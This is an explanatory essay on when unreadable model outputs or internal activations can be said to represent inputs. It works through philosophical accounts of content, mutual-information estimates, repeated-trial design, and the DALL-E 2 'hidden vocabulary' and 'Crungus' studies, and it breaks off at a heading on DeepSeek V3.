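# Ascribing content to unreadable outputs and internal states of AI models

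## The question and the terms needed to ask it

AI models turn inputs such as text and photographs into outputs, and on the way they compute long lists of internal numbers. Some of these results make no sense to a human reader, such as a string of letters in no known language, a picture without a recognisable subject, or a pattern of numbers deep inside the model. Yet some inputs produce the same string or pattern, or one much like it, each time the model receives them. When does such a regularity show that the string or pattern represents the input, roughly as a word or a map represents something? Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of how models work inside, face this question whenever they claim that a model "represents" something. Philosophers of mind have long faced a version of it: how can one physical thing be about another?

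In an invented case, a researcher shows a model photographs, one at a time, and asks for a one-word reply. The model prints either "vornek" or "salit", words that nobody can read. For bridges it prints "vornek" 95 times in 100 and "salit" the other five. For harbours the proportions are reversed.

Ordinary variation between runs can explain the stray replies. At each step a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The numbers its layers compute on the way from the input to those probabilities are its activations. The software then usually draws one token at random according to the probabilities, so the same photograph can yield different words on different runs. Servers can add further variation. The newsletter *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* describes a September 2025 post in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI research group,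 traced differing answers to the way servers batch requests, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

### The inference in steps

Someone who concludes that "vornek" stands for bridges is reasoning like this:

1. The same input gives similar outputs.
2. Different inputs give different outputs.
3. So the output type represents the input.

Neither premise supports much on its own, because a model could satisfy step 1 by printing "vornek" for every input, or step 2 by printing new gibberish every time. Repeated trials test both premises together by showing whether the words vary more between photographs than between runs on the same photograph. Clustering affects which outputs count as "similar" or "different", and therefore what counts as an output type. The types are obvious when there are only two distinct words, but grouping ten thousand strings that share a few letters requires choosing a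 measure of distance.

Most of the difficulties are in step 3. "The input" is ambiguous because a photograph of a bridge usually also contains water, long straight lines and some sky, and an investigator has to vary these one at a time to find out which of them the word tracks. "Represents" is harder to settle. The relevant evidence includes tests of use, in which an investigator deletes or swaps the word to see what changes downstream, and tests of whether the word can be in error. An investigator can also apply all three steps to activations instead of printed words and train a second model to describe those activations in English, but those descriptions also need checking. People who raise the objection from conventions of language accept steps 1 and 2 but deny that step 3 could ever follow from this kind of evidence.

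The argument is invalid as it stands, because one can accept both premises and reject the conclusion without contradiction. It needs a further premise about what it takes for a state to represent something. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* summarises a paper in which Chalmers sets out two candidates. On his information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so steps 1 and 2 nearly establish step 3. On his use principle, what a state represents depends on what it does in the system, which steps 1 and 2 don't cover. Philosophers have not settled the matter. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) lists information, function, structural correspondence and downstream use as things that might determine content, alone or in combination, but does not choose among them.

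### Vehicle, content, ascription

A vehicle is the thing that represents, and its content is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay addressed to interpretability researchers, recommends these two terms because the field's usual word, "feature", covers both. Some papers use "feature" for something in the network's layers, while others use it for something in the world that a neuron responds to, such as redness or a dog's snout. "The model has a bridge feature" could therefore be a claim about the network's internals or about bridges.

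In the invented case, the printed string "vornek" is one candidate vehicle, and the activation pattern that leads to it is another. Vehicles of the second kind can be hard to identify because trained networks tend to spread information over many neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that the vehicle may be something like a set of points in the space of possible activations.

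The content of "vornek", if it has one, is whatever the word can be right or wrong about. The obvious guess is "bridge", but English may have no word for it. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a data-mining system that searches for the cause of falling lifespans and identifies a factor that matches none of our categories. They also argue that printing "Lucie is high risk" is not enough for a system to mean that Lucie is high risk. We can therefore read a vehicle without knowing its content. If the model printed "bridge" instead of "vornek", the researcher would feel much more confident, but the trials alone would not justify the added confidence.

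An ascription is an investigator's claim, based on evidence, that a vehicle has a certain content. Ascriptions vary in strength, and evidence for a weak one is often taken as evidence for a strong one. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who recovers information about location from a model's activations. That finding is weaker than a finding that the model itself uses the information to tell locations apart.

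### Information, consumers and error

A vehicle carries information about something when the two depend on each other statistically, so that learning one changes the odds on the other. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise in learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains after learning Y. Let X be the kind of photograph, with bridges and harbours in equal numbers, and let Y be the word the model prints. Before the word appears, the uncertainty is one bit. Seeing "vornek" makes a bridge nineteen times as likely as a harbour, and "salit" does the reverse, so about 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain. The word therefore carries about 0.71 bits about the photograph. If the model had printed "vornek" for 52% of bridges and 48% of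 harbours, the word would carry about 0.001 bits, which is very little but more than zero.

This measure is a poor definition of representation for two reasons. First, it is symmetrical, so the photograph also carries 0.71 bits about the word, yet nobody thinks a picture of a bridge represents "vornek". Second, a thing can carry information about much that it does not represent. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the streets, but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it, and "vornek" presumably carries information about the model's training data as well as about bridges. Yetman therefore adds three conditions: the system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour towards the feature in question, and the vehicle must play a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He proposes that these conditions and carrying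 information are jointly sufficient, but leaves open whether all of them are necessary.

Exploiting requires a consumer, something that takes in the vehicle and acts on it. For example, a second program might receive only the model's word, never the photograph, and send out a road crew when the word is "vornek" and a boat when it is "salit". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, allows the user of a representation to be the whole system, one of its parts or an outsider, and points out that a change of user can change the content. A baby's internal state of distress may represent only the baby's own condition to the baby, while for baby and parent together it represents a need for help. If only the researcher ever acts on "vornek", by sorting photographs, then the word is useful to the researcher, but whether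 it does anything for the model is still open.

A vehicle misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. The model replies "vornek" to five in a hundred photographs of harbours. Those replies are errors if the word has the content *bridge*, but only the rarer output if it has no content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* borrows a three-part test from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Under this test, a vehicle represents a property, in the context of a task, if it bears information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the vehicle could misrepresent the property. The trials with photographs provide evidence only about the first condition.

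### Two senses of "means"

A researcher who writes that "vornek means bridge" could be claiming that vornek means bridge in the way that smoke means fire, or in the way that the word "fire" means fire. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called the first natural meaning and the second non-natural meaning, and proposed ways to tell them apart. If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient must have measles. But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor can make a mistake. The rings also differ from the spots in that somebody meant something by them.

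For Grice, the difference lies in the speaker's intentions. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce a belief in an audience and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the belief. Showing a man a photograph of his wife with a lover does not meet this condition, since the photograph would convince him even if he found it by accident. Drawing him a picture of the same scene does, because the drawing would convince him only if he thought someone was trying to tell him something.

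Grice built this account after rejecting a causal one with the following counterexample. Many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers who see the coat infer the dance. The coat has reliable causes and reliable effects on belief, but it does not mean, in the non-natural sense, that its wearer is going dancing. The case has the same structure when a model repeatedly outputs "vornek" at bridges and a researcher learns to expect a bridge on seeing the word.

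Strictly speaking, "vornek" does not have natural meaning at the harbours where it turns up, because natural meaning cannot be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes a parallel point about the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom nothing can carry the information that there is a fire unless there is a fire. The statistical notion of carrying information is looser than both and allows for the five per cent.

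Non-natural meaning seems harder to attribute to models. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words get their meanings from speakers' intentions and other attitudes, and that language models lack the attitudes required. If so, "vornek" means nothing, but neither does any plain English sentence from the same model, so the argument gives no special reason to doubt that unreadable outputs have meaning. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* challenges Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning with instruments that display their readings in ordinary words. A fuel gauge that lights up the word "empty" is both a natural sign of an empty tank and a piece of English. A model that prints words might be a very elaborate case of the same thing.

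Grice's account fits activations badly, because nobody utters them to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* separates derived meaning, which a symbol like "%" gets from a collective arrangement, from the underived meaning that thoughts seem to have without one. It also notes that Grice took the content of speakers' intentions for granted. Anyone who ascribes content to an activation pattern is usually claiming that the content is underived and that it can be false, which is more than we claim when we say that smoke means fire.

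### How much "represents" can claim

Baker and colleagues start from properties that a state may have: it carries information, the information bears on the system's goals, its format suits some later process, and a later process uses it. From these they build three levels, which they treat as tools for different research purposes. They do not try to say which states really are representations. Higher levels are not better than lower ones, and the levels do not strictly nest. The review is about internal states, so applying it to a printed word goes slightly beyond its scope.

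Level 1 treats representations as information. Any non-constant function of some data represents that data, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. "Vornek" meets this standard if its frequency really differs between bridges and harbours, even at 52 against 48. The standard is so low that it also admits a checksum, the short code that a computer calculates from a file to detect damage. A checksum is unreadable, the same photograph always gives the same one, and different photographs nearly always give different ones. It passes steps 1 and 2 better than the invented model does, yet hardly anyone would say that the checksum of a bridge photograph is about a bridge. "Vornek" improves on the checksum by grouping different photographs of bridges together, but this is still only a fact about correlation.

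At Level 1, a representation also cannot be wrong. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual scene reaches to the wrong side of things, yet their visual system holds as much information about the scene as before. Likewise, if the model swapped its two words throughout, the figure would still be 0.71 bits. Level 1 doesn't pick out a single content either. At this level, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges represents an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a patch of texture all at once.

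Level 2 concerns whether a system could use the information, meaning whether it is relevant to a goal, in a workable format, or both. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for the way through, but relevant to one trying to climb out. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but they need much more processing before a simple decoder can extract it. "Vornek" is in a workable format, since any program can tell two words apart. Its relevance depends on the task, which the investigator chooses. Once there is a task, such as finding bridges, "vornek" at a harbour is also, in a sense, an error.

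At Level 3, the state has to affect what the system does. When people or monkeys judge which way a field of dots is drifting, many of their neurons carry information about direction, but only those that affect the judgement meet this requirement. Neuroscientists showed that one area of the monkey brain meets it by intervening on that area and observing that the monkeys' decisions changed. The equivalent test for "vornek" is to replace the word before it reaches the second program and see whether the boat goes out. More photographs could not replace this test. Even a positive result does not fully settle what the content is. Researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain drives its snapping at prey, but they still disagree about whether the state there represents food or small moving objects.

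Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, requires still more. Wu ranks activations above smoke, as "statistical encodings" that compress regularities in data, but reserves a stronger term for states that stand for a target, that later operations treat according to what they are about, and that can misrepresent. The last condition is the most demanding, because the mismatch has to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgment. A researcher holding the harbour photograph can see that "vornek" is the wrong word for it, but on Wu's terms the word misrepresents the photograph only if something in the model, or in whatever consumes its words, also treats it as wrong.

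## Repeated trials and whether the output depends on the input

If a model produced "vornek" as often for harbours as for bridges, there would be little reason to ask what the word represents. A repeated-trial test first checks whether the output depends on the input, by comparing the variation between inputs with the variation between runs on the same input. Several easy mistakes can produce striking regularity in outputs that don't depend on the input's subject, and most of the test's design is meant to prevent them.

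### Setting up the trials

Suppose the researcher now has four photographs, of a bridge, a harbour, a forest and a kitchen, and the model replies with one of four words. The researcher chooses the photographs and the number of runs in advance, say 25 runs each, because anyone free to drop photographs later can usually find four that seem to work. The researcher then does the hundred runs in random order. If the photographs were run one after another, a server update halfway through could change the replies to the last two, and the change would look like an effect of what those photographs show.

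Every run needs fresh sampling to measure how strongly the model favours "vornek" over the alternatives. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of the next token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token. A seed is the number that starts the software's random-number generator, so reusing a seed reproduces the same choices. With the temperature at zero or the seed fixed, the bridge photograph would bring the same reply all 25 times, apart from small server effects. That would show only that the system is deterministic. A program that picked a word from the photograph's checksum would be just as consistent, so the 25 replies count as one observation.

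In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) gave the image generator Midjourney 130 prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, all with one seed, and the same few pictures kept coming back. When they changed the seed but kept the prompt, they got different pictures that shared some motifs, though a viewer might not have connected them. Fixed seeds are still useful for comparing inputs, because if every input runs with the same 25 different seeds, no input gets luckier draws than another.

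Each run also needs a fresh session, because in a continuing conversation the model's earlier replies become part of its next input. If it happens to print "vornek" for the first bridge, it may print "vornek" 24 more times by copying its earlier replies, and a second conversation about the same bridge might repeat "salit" instead. The usual statistical tests treat the runs as independent, so they would not detect this.

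The researcher should also vary the wording of the instruction ("Reply with one word", "Name this picture"), using the same set of wordings for every photograph. A result that holds for only one phrasing may be an accident of that phrasing. When the input is text, the researcher keeps the subject and changes the words. If a model prints "harvoub" when the prompt says "harbour", it may only be garbling the spelling, in which case it will stop printing "harvoub" when the prompt says "port" instead.

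Real outputs are rarely as tidy as four distinct words, so a sorter has to decide, for example, whether "vornik" counts as "vornek". A sorter told that "vornik" came from the bridge input will be inclined to accept it, and might reject the same string from the kitchen input. The researcher therefore removes the input labels before sorting starts, whether the sorter is a person or another model.

The last safeguard is to test on held-out trials, which played no part in forming the hypothesis. The researcher uses the first hundred runs to write down a rule ("vornek" for the bridge, "salit" for the harbour and so on), then collects forty new ones and tries to name the photograph from the word alone. A rule that does no better than chance gets about ten right. Without this step, the researcher can pick the best matches after seeing all the strings, and some will match by luck.

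### How much the output depends on the input

Suppose that for each photograph the model prints the expected word in 20 of 25 runs, and the other five replies fall evenly on the other three words. Overall the four words are equally common, so before we know the photograph our uncertainty about the word is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once we know the photograph, one word has probability 0.8 and each of the others about 0.067, which leaves

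0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(15) ≈ 0.26 + 0.78 = 1.04 bits.

The mutual information is the difference, about 0.96 bits out of a possible 2. (This figure splits five evenly three ways. With whole counts of two, two and one, it is 0.97.) A word that is right 80% of the time carries less than half the maximum because there is still a one-in-five chance that it is a stray, and a stray could have come from any of the other three photographs.

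Some of the 0.96 bits is an artefact of the sample size. Even if the words had no connection with the photographs, a hundred trials would come out a little uneven by luck, and the formula counts any unevenness as information. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the main term of this bias as

(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n,

where r is the number of inputs, s the number of output types and n the number of trials. Here that is 3 × 3 / 200 = 0.045. The unit is the nat, which uses natural logarithms, and the equivalent is about 0.06 bits. Subtracting it leaves roughly 0.90. With only five runs per photograph, the same term would be about 0.32 bits, enough to make a meaningless set of words look quite informative.

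A shuffle test measures the chance level without relying on a formula. The researcher keeps the hundred outputs in place, reassigns the photograph labels to them at random and recalculates the mutual information. This breaks any real link between photograph and word, so any mutual information that remains is due to chance. *fastMI* (2022) describes this as a general test of whether two variables are independent, in which the shuffle is repeated many times and the real value is compared with the shuffled ones. Neuroscientists have long done the same with recordings from brain cells. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* shuffled the labels 100 times and counted a cell as informative only if its real value exceeded all 100 shuffled values. Researchers can also subtract the average shuffled value to get a corrected estimate, though *Adaptation towards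 scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* warns that this slightly understates the information when the true dependence is strong.

In the example, the shuffled values would average about 0.06 bits, and only about one in twenty would exceed 0.12, so 0.96 is far higher than luck would plausibly produce. Suppose instead that each photograph gets its expected word in ten runs of 25 and each of the other three words in five. The expected word is twice as common as any other, but the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, well within the range that shuffling produces. Held-out trials could still support the claim. If the researcher had fixed the four pairings beforehand and then got 40 matches in a hundred new trials, where guessing gives about 25, the probability of doing so well by luck would be below one in a thousand. The shuffle test is weaker here because it allows for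 every possible pattern in the table, while the held-out test checks only the predicted one.

Both the formula and the shuffle fail when outputs rarely repeat. If the model printed a different string on each of the hundred runs, each string would occur with only one photograph, and the mutual information would come out at 2 bits, the maximum, both before and after shuffling. *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus* identifies the ratio of trials per input to distinct responses as the one that matters most for correcting the bias. In the four-word example this ratio is 25 to 4, which is ample. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) proposes an estimator for cases with many states on one side and few on the other. The more usual remedy is to group similar strings first,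 though this has its own difficulties.

### DALL-E 2's "hidden vocabulary"

The best-known attempt to read a model's gibberish was made without most of these precautions. When asked for a picture with writing in it, DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, often produced letters that formed no word in any language. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022) claimed that this text was less random than it looked and that the model seemed to have developed its own vocabulary.

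Daras and Dimakis had no access to the model's internals, so they could only send prompts and look at the pictures. One prompt was "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles." They copied out the strings that appeared in the picture and sent each one back as a new prompt. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. They suggested that the farmers were talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables. When they repeated the farmers prompt, they got the string "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced pictures of bugs and pests. A prompt about two whales discussing food gave a string that they read as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea.", which produced pictures of seafood.

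Daras and Dimakis reported few counts. About half the images for the "Contarra" string showed bugs or pests, and the rest showed other things, mostly animals. They described "Apoploe vesrreaitais" as much more robust, but *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that they did not say how many attempts this was based on. When they asked for it in different artistic styles, the pictures still showed something that flies, though sometimes an insect instead of a bird. A prompt for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" eating the "Contarra" string gave birds eating bugs in some of the images. They acknowledged that a string sometimes gave random images and that finding robust ones took a lot of experimentation. But readers can't tell how surprising the successes are without knowing how many strings they tried.

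Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied on Twitter that the model had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, he got things from the sea when he added "3D render" to the bug prompt, and grandmothers when he added "cartoons", so the association did not hold when the wording changed. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* gives his best guess, "random chance", and his more reluctant suggestion that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" might look like the two-part Latin name of a bird or bug. He also conceded that the string gave birds every time and that this needed explaining.

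Daras answered that the vocabulary worked in easy prompts but failed in hard ones, so that "vicootes" meant vegetables only in some contexts. He added that unpredictable behaviour is a security problem even if it happens one time in ten. This is a fair point about security but a weak defence of the vocabulary, since a string that produces images of vegetables only one time in ten would hardly count as a word for them.

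The rate of one in two for bugs is harder to dismiss, but judging it requires knowing how often meaningless text produces bugs anyway, and Daras and Dimakis gave no figure for this. *Reading tea leaves*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, reported a rough control in which DALL-E 2 was given the string "wltlttf", which came from an old neural network for naming paint colours. The model produced crisp, identifiable images for that string too, so clear pictures alone don't distinguish the model's own gibberish from gibberish from other sources. *Do AI systems really have their own secret language*, in The Conversation, observed that DALL-E 2 had no way to indicate that it could not interpret a prompt, so it always produced an image.

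The experiment also combined two questions. The first is whether the gibberish depends on the request, for example whether asking for vegetables makes "Vicootes" more likely than asking for whales does. The second is whether the next picture depends on the gibberish. Most of the evidence from Daras and Dimakis concerns the second question, and shows at best that the model responds consistently to certain strings. For the farmers to be talking about birds in a hidden vocabulary, the gibberish would also have to depend on the request. The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) objected that the same request gives different "secret words" every time. He thought the strings were random, but that random strings can still fall in consistent regions of the space where the model relates text to images.

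AI Weirdness tried feeding the text in generated images back in as prompts on a small scale, with mixed results. A request for a message in tea leaves produced "Te at Ecnge", which as a prompt gave mostly tea, but also a stork. Messages from another attempt gave energy drinks or plates of food. A chart of common mammals included a snail labelled "cnlomeno", and that string gave food in bowls and grand architecture. The post tentatively concluded that the text is not random, since some of it was visibly a mangled copy of the request, such as "Commmals" for "common mammals". This shows that the output depends on the spelling of the input. A prompt in another language would be a good way to test for this dependence.

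The other weakness was that Daras and Dimakis interpreted the results after seeing them. The request was about vegetables, one string produced images of birds, and they found a story in which farmers would mention birds. A story would have been just as easy to find if the string had produced tractors or rain. A judge who had to match strings to requests, without knowing which came from which, could not have relied on such stories.

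### Word parts

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces images of birds because CLIP, the model that DALL-E 2 used to turn a prompt into numbers, places the string close to the word "bird". Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggested a possible, perhaps partial, explanation for this closeness. CLIP divides unfamiliar words into fragments that occur in other words. "Apoploe" appears to begin with fragments from *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names for two families of birds, and those fragments would often have accompanied pictures of birds during training.

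Millière then built strings meant to produce images of subjects he had chosen. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL-E 2 drew birds for it. It also drew birds for "voiscellpajaraux", which cuts the words without regard to the fragments CLIP uses, so an exact match of fragments cannot be the whole explanation. General resemblance can be enough, as with the invented place name "Woldenbüchel", which produced typical views of a German or Austrian village. Millière showed sample images and gave no success rates, but he chose each target before seeing the pictures, which makes his successes better evidence than a meaning that somebody finds afterwards.

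The associations are specific to particular models. DALL-E mini, a smaller generator with different training data and a different way of splitting words, drew houses for "voiscellpajaraux". Millière suggests it may have responded to the string's French look, since the houses also looked French.

Under this explanation, the pictures still depend on the string, but the model did not invent a word. If "vornek" turned out to contain pieces of several languages' words for bridge, its link with the photographs would be as strong as before but would come from human languages.

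### "Crungus" and other invented creatures

Also in 2022, people noticed that the nonsense word "Crungus" reliably produced images of a distinctive creature across different seeds and image generators. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) suggests that this happens because parts of the word have associations from real words. "Cr-" begins "crash" and "crush", "-ung-" occurs in "fungus" and "dungeon", and "-us" ends many Latin names for organisms. Linguists call a cluster of sounds with such associations a phonestheme.

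To test the idea, Fraser built 200 nonsense words from phonesthemes and compared them with 100 random pronounceable strings, 50 unpronounceable runs of consonants, and four words expected to give consistent images: "crungus", "goblin", "fungus" and "mushroom". Fraser used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, to make sixteen images from each of the 354 strings, with the same sixteen seeds for every string. For each of the 5,664 images, Fraser used CLIP to find the most similar other image in the collection. A string's score is the share of its sixteen images whose closest match came from the same string.

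| Group | Strings | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from phonesthemes | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Random pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Unpronounceable consonants | 50 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Known to work, including "crungus" | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 |

The phonestheme words did better than the random pronounceable ones by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference that chance would produce about once in 100,000 experiments. Fraser reports no separate score for "crungus", but only "mushroom" among the four scored a perfect 1.0, and the other three averaged about 0.56.

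If the images had nothing to do with the strings, an image's closest match would come from the same string with probability 0.00265, because only 15 of the other 5,663 images share its string. Even the consonant strings, which were controls, averaged 0.141, more than fifty times that figure. At least half of them scored zero, so a minority produced that average. Some meaningless strings therefore get recurring pictures from this model even though nobody designed them to, much as AI Weirdness found with its paint-colour string.

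Seven phonestheme words had perfect scores. Fraser searched for possible sources of each one in the model's training data and excluded four of the words. "Skogum", for example, gave forests, and *skog* is Swedish for forest. The remaining three were "snudgeoid", which gave robots, "crashax", which gave off-road buggies, and "broomix", which gave a cartoon character in the style of *Asterix*. Two of the random strings with perfect scores were also real words, "gopis" (milkmaids in Hindu tradition) and "coxen" (from Coxen's fig-parrot, an Australian bird).

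Fraser seems to have applied the exclusions unevenly, rejecting "crashor" because it contains "crash" and "groomus" because it contains "groom", but keeping "crashax" and "broomix", which contain "crash" and "broom". The stricter standard would leave only "snudgeoid", and even that ends like "android". Length could also explain some of the gap between groups, since the phonestheme words have five to nine letters and the patterns Fraser lists for the random pronounceable strings have three to five. In addition, Stable Diffusion receives letters, not sounds. Much of the result could therefore be the same word-part effect that Millière described, measured with far better counts.

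Fraser lists other limits, including the use of a single family of models and the lack of human judges. One part of CLIP encodes the prompts for Stable Diffusion, and another part measured how alike the images were. People might group the images differently.

### Default images

A model's outputs can also be consistent because it produces the same one whenever it fails to recognise the input. Simonen and colleagues use the term "default images" for similar images that appear in response to unrelated prompts. Their 130 prompts, which included fantasy names, misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog, produced 520 images. Two of the researchers sorted the images by eye and identified ten defaults, including one they named "Lady-Birdhead", a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

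They then looked for defaults among 757,728 images that Midjourney had made for its users from short prompts. They grouped images that looked alike and discarded any group whose prompts shared words or subjects. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, a little under 5% of the total. They caution that this percentage depends on their filters and does not measure how common defaults are on Midjourney. None of the ten defaults from the first study reappeared, as they had expected, because most users' images come from random seeds.

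Someone who repeats only one strange input can mistake a default output for a response specific to that input. If the model is given the same unfamiliar name 25 times, the woman with the bird may appear often enough to look like its picture of that person. Other unfamiliar names would produce her too, so the mutual information between name and picture would be close to zero. Defaults don't explain the DALL-E 2 strings, though, because "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced different things. They may explain some of the low scores in Fraser's control groups, because if several unrecognised strings share a default, the closest match to an image will often come from a different string than the one that produced it.

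A default output is harder to notice when the model recognises only some of the inputs. Suppose the model has a reliable word for the bridge and another for the harbour, but prints "salit" for both the forest and the kitchen because it recognises neither. The mutual information is then 1.5 bits out of 2, higher than in the worked example, and the outputs would easily pass the shuffle test. Only the full table of photographs against words shows that the model prints "salit" for both the forest and the kitchen. A researcher who had tested the forest without the kitchen would probably have recorded "salit" as the word for forests. To guard against this, the set should include several photographs that are unfamiliar to the model and have nothing else in common.

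## Clustering outputs that nobody can read

The repeated-trial test doesn't work well when outputs rarely repeat, and a model that prints fifty unreadable letters may never print the same fifty twice. Someone then has to decide which strings count as the same sign. Any reader of English knows that "harbour" and "harbor" are one word. For unreadable text, where nobody has that knowledge, the usual substitute is clustering, in which software groups outputs that are close together by some chosen measure.

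### Turning strings into distances

Clustering software generally works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, so the researcher has to convert each string into one. A simple way is to count pairs of neighbouring letters. "Vornek" contains *vo*, *or*, *rn*, *ne* and *ek*, so its vector has a 1 for each of those pairs and a 0 for every other pair. A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction:

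cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when the strings have no pairs in common. The strings "vornek" and "vornik" share three of their five pairs, which gives 0.6. Another measure is edit distance, the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. It takes one edit to turn "vornek" into "vornik" and six to turn it into "salit".

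Now suppose the model also prints "nekvor". It shares four of its five letter pairs with "vornek", which gives a cosine similarity of 0.8 and makes it closer to "vornek" than "vornik" is. But it is six edits away from "vornek", as far as "salit" is. Letter pairs would suit a model that shuffles chunks of its words, while edit distance would suit one that makes spelling mistakes. The researcher doesn't know which kind of model this is, but whether "nekvor" and "vornek" count as the same sign depends on the measure chosen.

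For longer texts, researchers mostly use an embedding model, a neural network that converts a text into a vector. Its developers train it on human language, typically to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. The distances between its vectors therefore approximate human judgements of similarity. Those judgements are useful for sorting newspaper articles, but there is no reason to expect them to fit a text that no human can read. The embedding model will split "vornek" into fragments and place it near words with similar fragments, much as CLIP seems to have done with Millière's made-up bird words. It could group strings because they look like Latin, or separate strings that the model being studied treats alike. One precaution is to cluster the same strings again by letter pairs or edit distance. A cluster that appears only with the embedding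 model may be a product of that model's training.

### Finding clusters and scoring them

Embeddings often contain thousands of numbers, and researchers usually compress them before clustering. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. UMAP, a newer method, is designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it. Either method can lose what the researcher is looking for. If the strings differ mostly in length, PCA will keep length and may discard a small but consistent difference between bridges and harbours. UMAP can exaggerate gaps, making nearly continuous data look like separate clusters.

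K-means, a widely used clustering method, requires the researcher to choose the number of clusters, k. The software places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It always returns k clusters, even from points scattered evenly at random, so researchers try several values of k and score the results.

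The silhouette score is one way to do this. For a single output, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

An output with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 scores 0.75. A score near 1 means that the output lies well inside its cluster, a score near 0 means that it lies on the border, and a negative score means that it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The average over all outputs is the score for the whole clustering. The formula doesn't use the inputs, so a high score shows only that the clusters are well separated.

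To compare clusters with inputs, the researcher needs another number, the adjusted Rand index. It considers every possible pair of outputs and counts the pairs that share both a cluster and an input label. Some pairs will do so by luck, so the index corrects for chance:

ARI = (shared − expected) / (maximum − expected).

Here "expected" is the count that random grouping would give with the same group sizes, and "maximum" is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a label. The index is 1 when clusters and labels match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance, though it can fall slightly below 0.

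### Two clean clusters that ignore the topic

In another invented case, the researcher sends a model 60 written prompts about bridges, harbours or forests. For each topic, ten prompts are one sentence long and ten fill a page. The model answers each prompt with a different unreadable string. The researcher clusters the strings and finds two tight groups of 30 with a high silhouette score. One group contains the replies to the short prompts, and the other contains the replies to the long ones.

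The adjusted Rand index with prompt length is exactly 1. For topic, the calculation starts from the 1,770 possible pairs of outputs, of which 870 share a cluster, 570 share a topic and 270 share both. Random grouping would give 570 × 870 / 1,770 ≈ 280 pairs that share both, and the maximum is (870 + 570) / 2 = 720. The index is therefore

(270 − 280) / (720 − 280) ≈ −0.02.

The clusters are clear and depend on the input, and they would pass the shuffle test against prompt length. But each cluster contains ten replies on each topic, so knowing a reply's cluster doesn't help identify the prompt's topic. The clusters may only reflect reply length. If long prompts get long replies, those replies have higher counts of every letter pair, and straight-line distance will separate them from the short ones. Cosine similarity ignores the size of a vector, so switching to it might make the two clusters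 disappear.

The researcher noticed this only because the design included both long and short prompts on every topic. If the only topics had been bridges and harbours, and every bridge prompt had been long and every harbour prompt short, the same two clusters would have matched the topics perfectly, with an index of 1.

The strings may still contain information about the topic, despite the −0.02. Among the long replies, the ones about bridges may resemble each other more than they resemble the others, but too slightly to affect a division into two clusters. The researcher can check this by clustering the long and short replies separately.

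### "Attractor states" in DeepSeek V3

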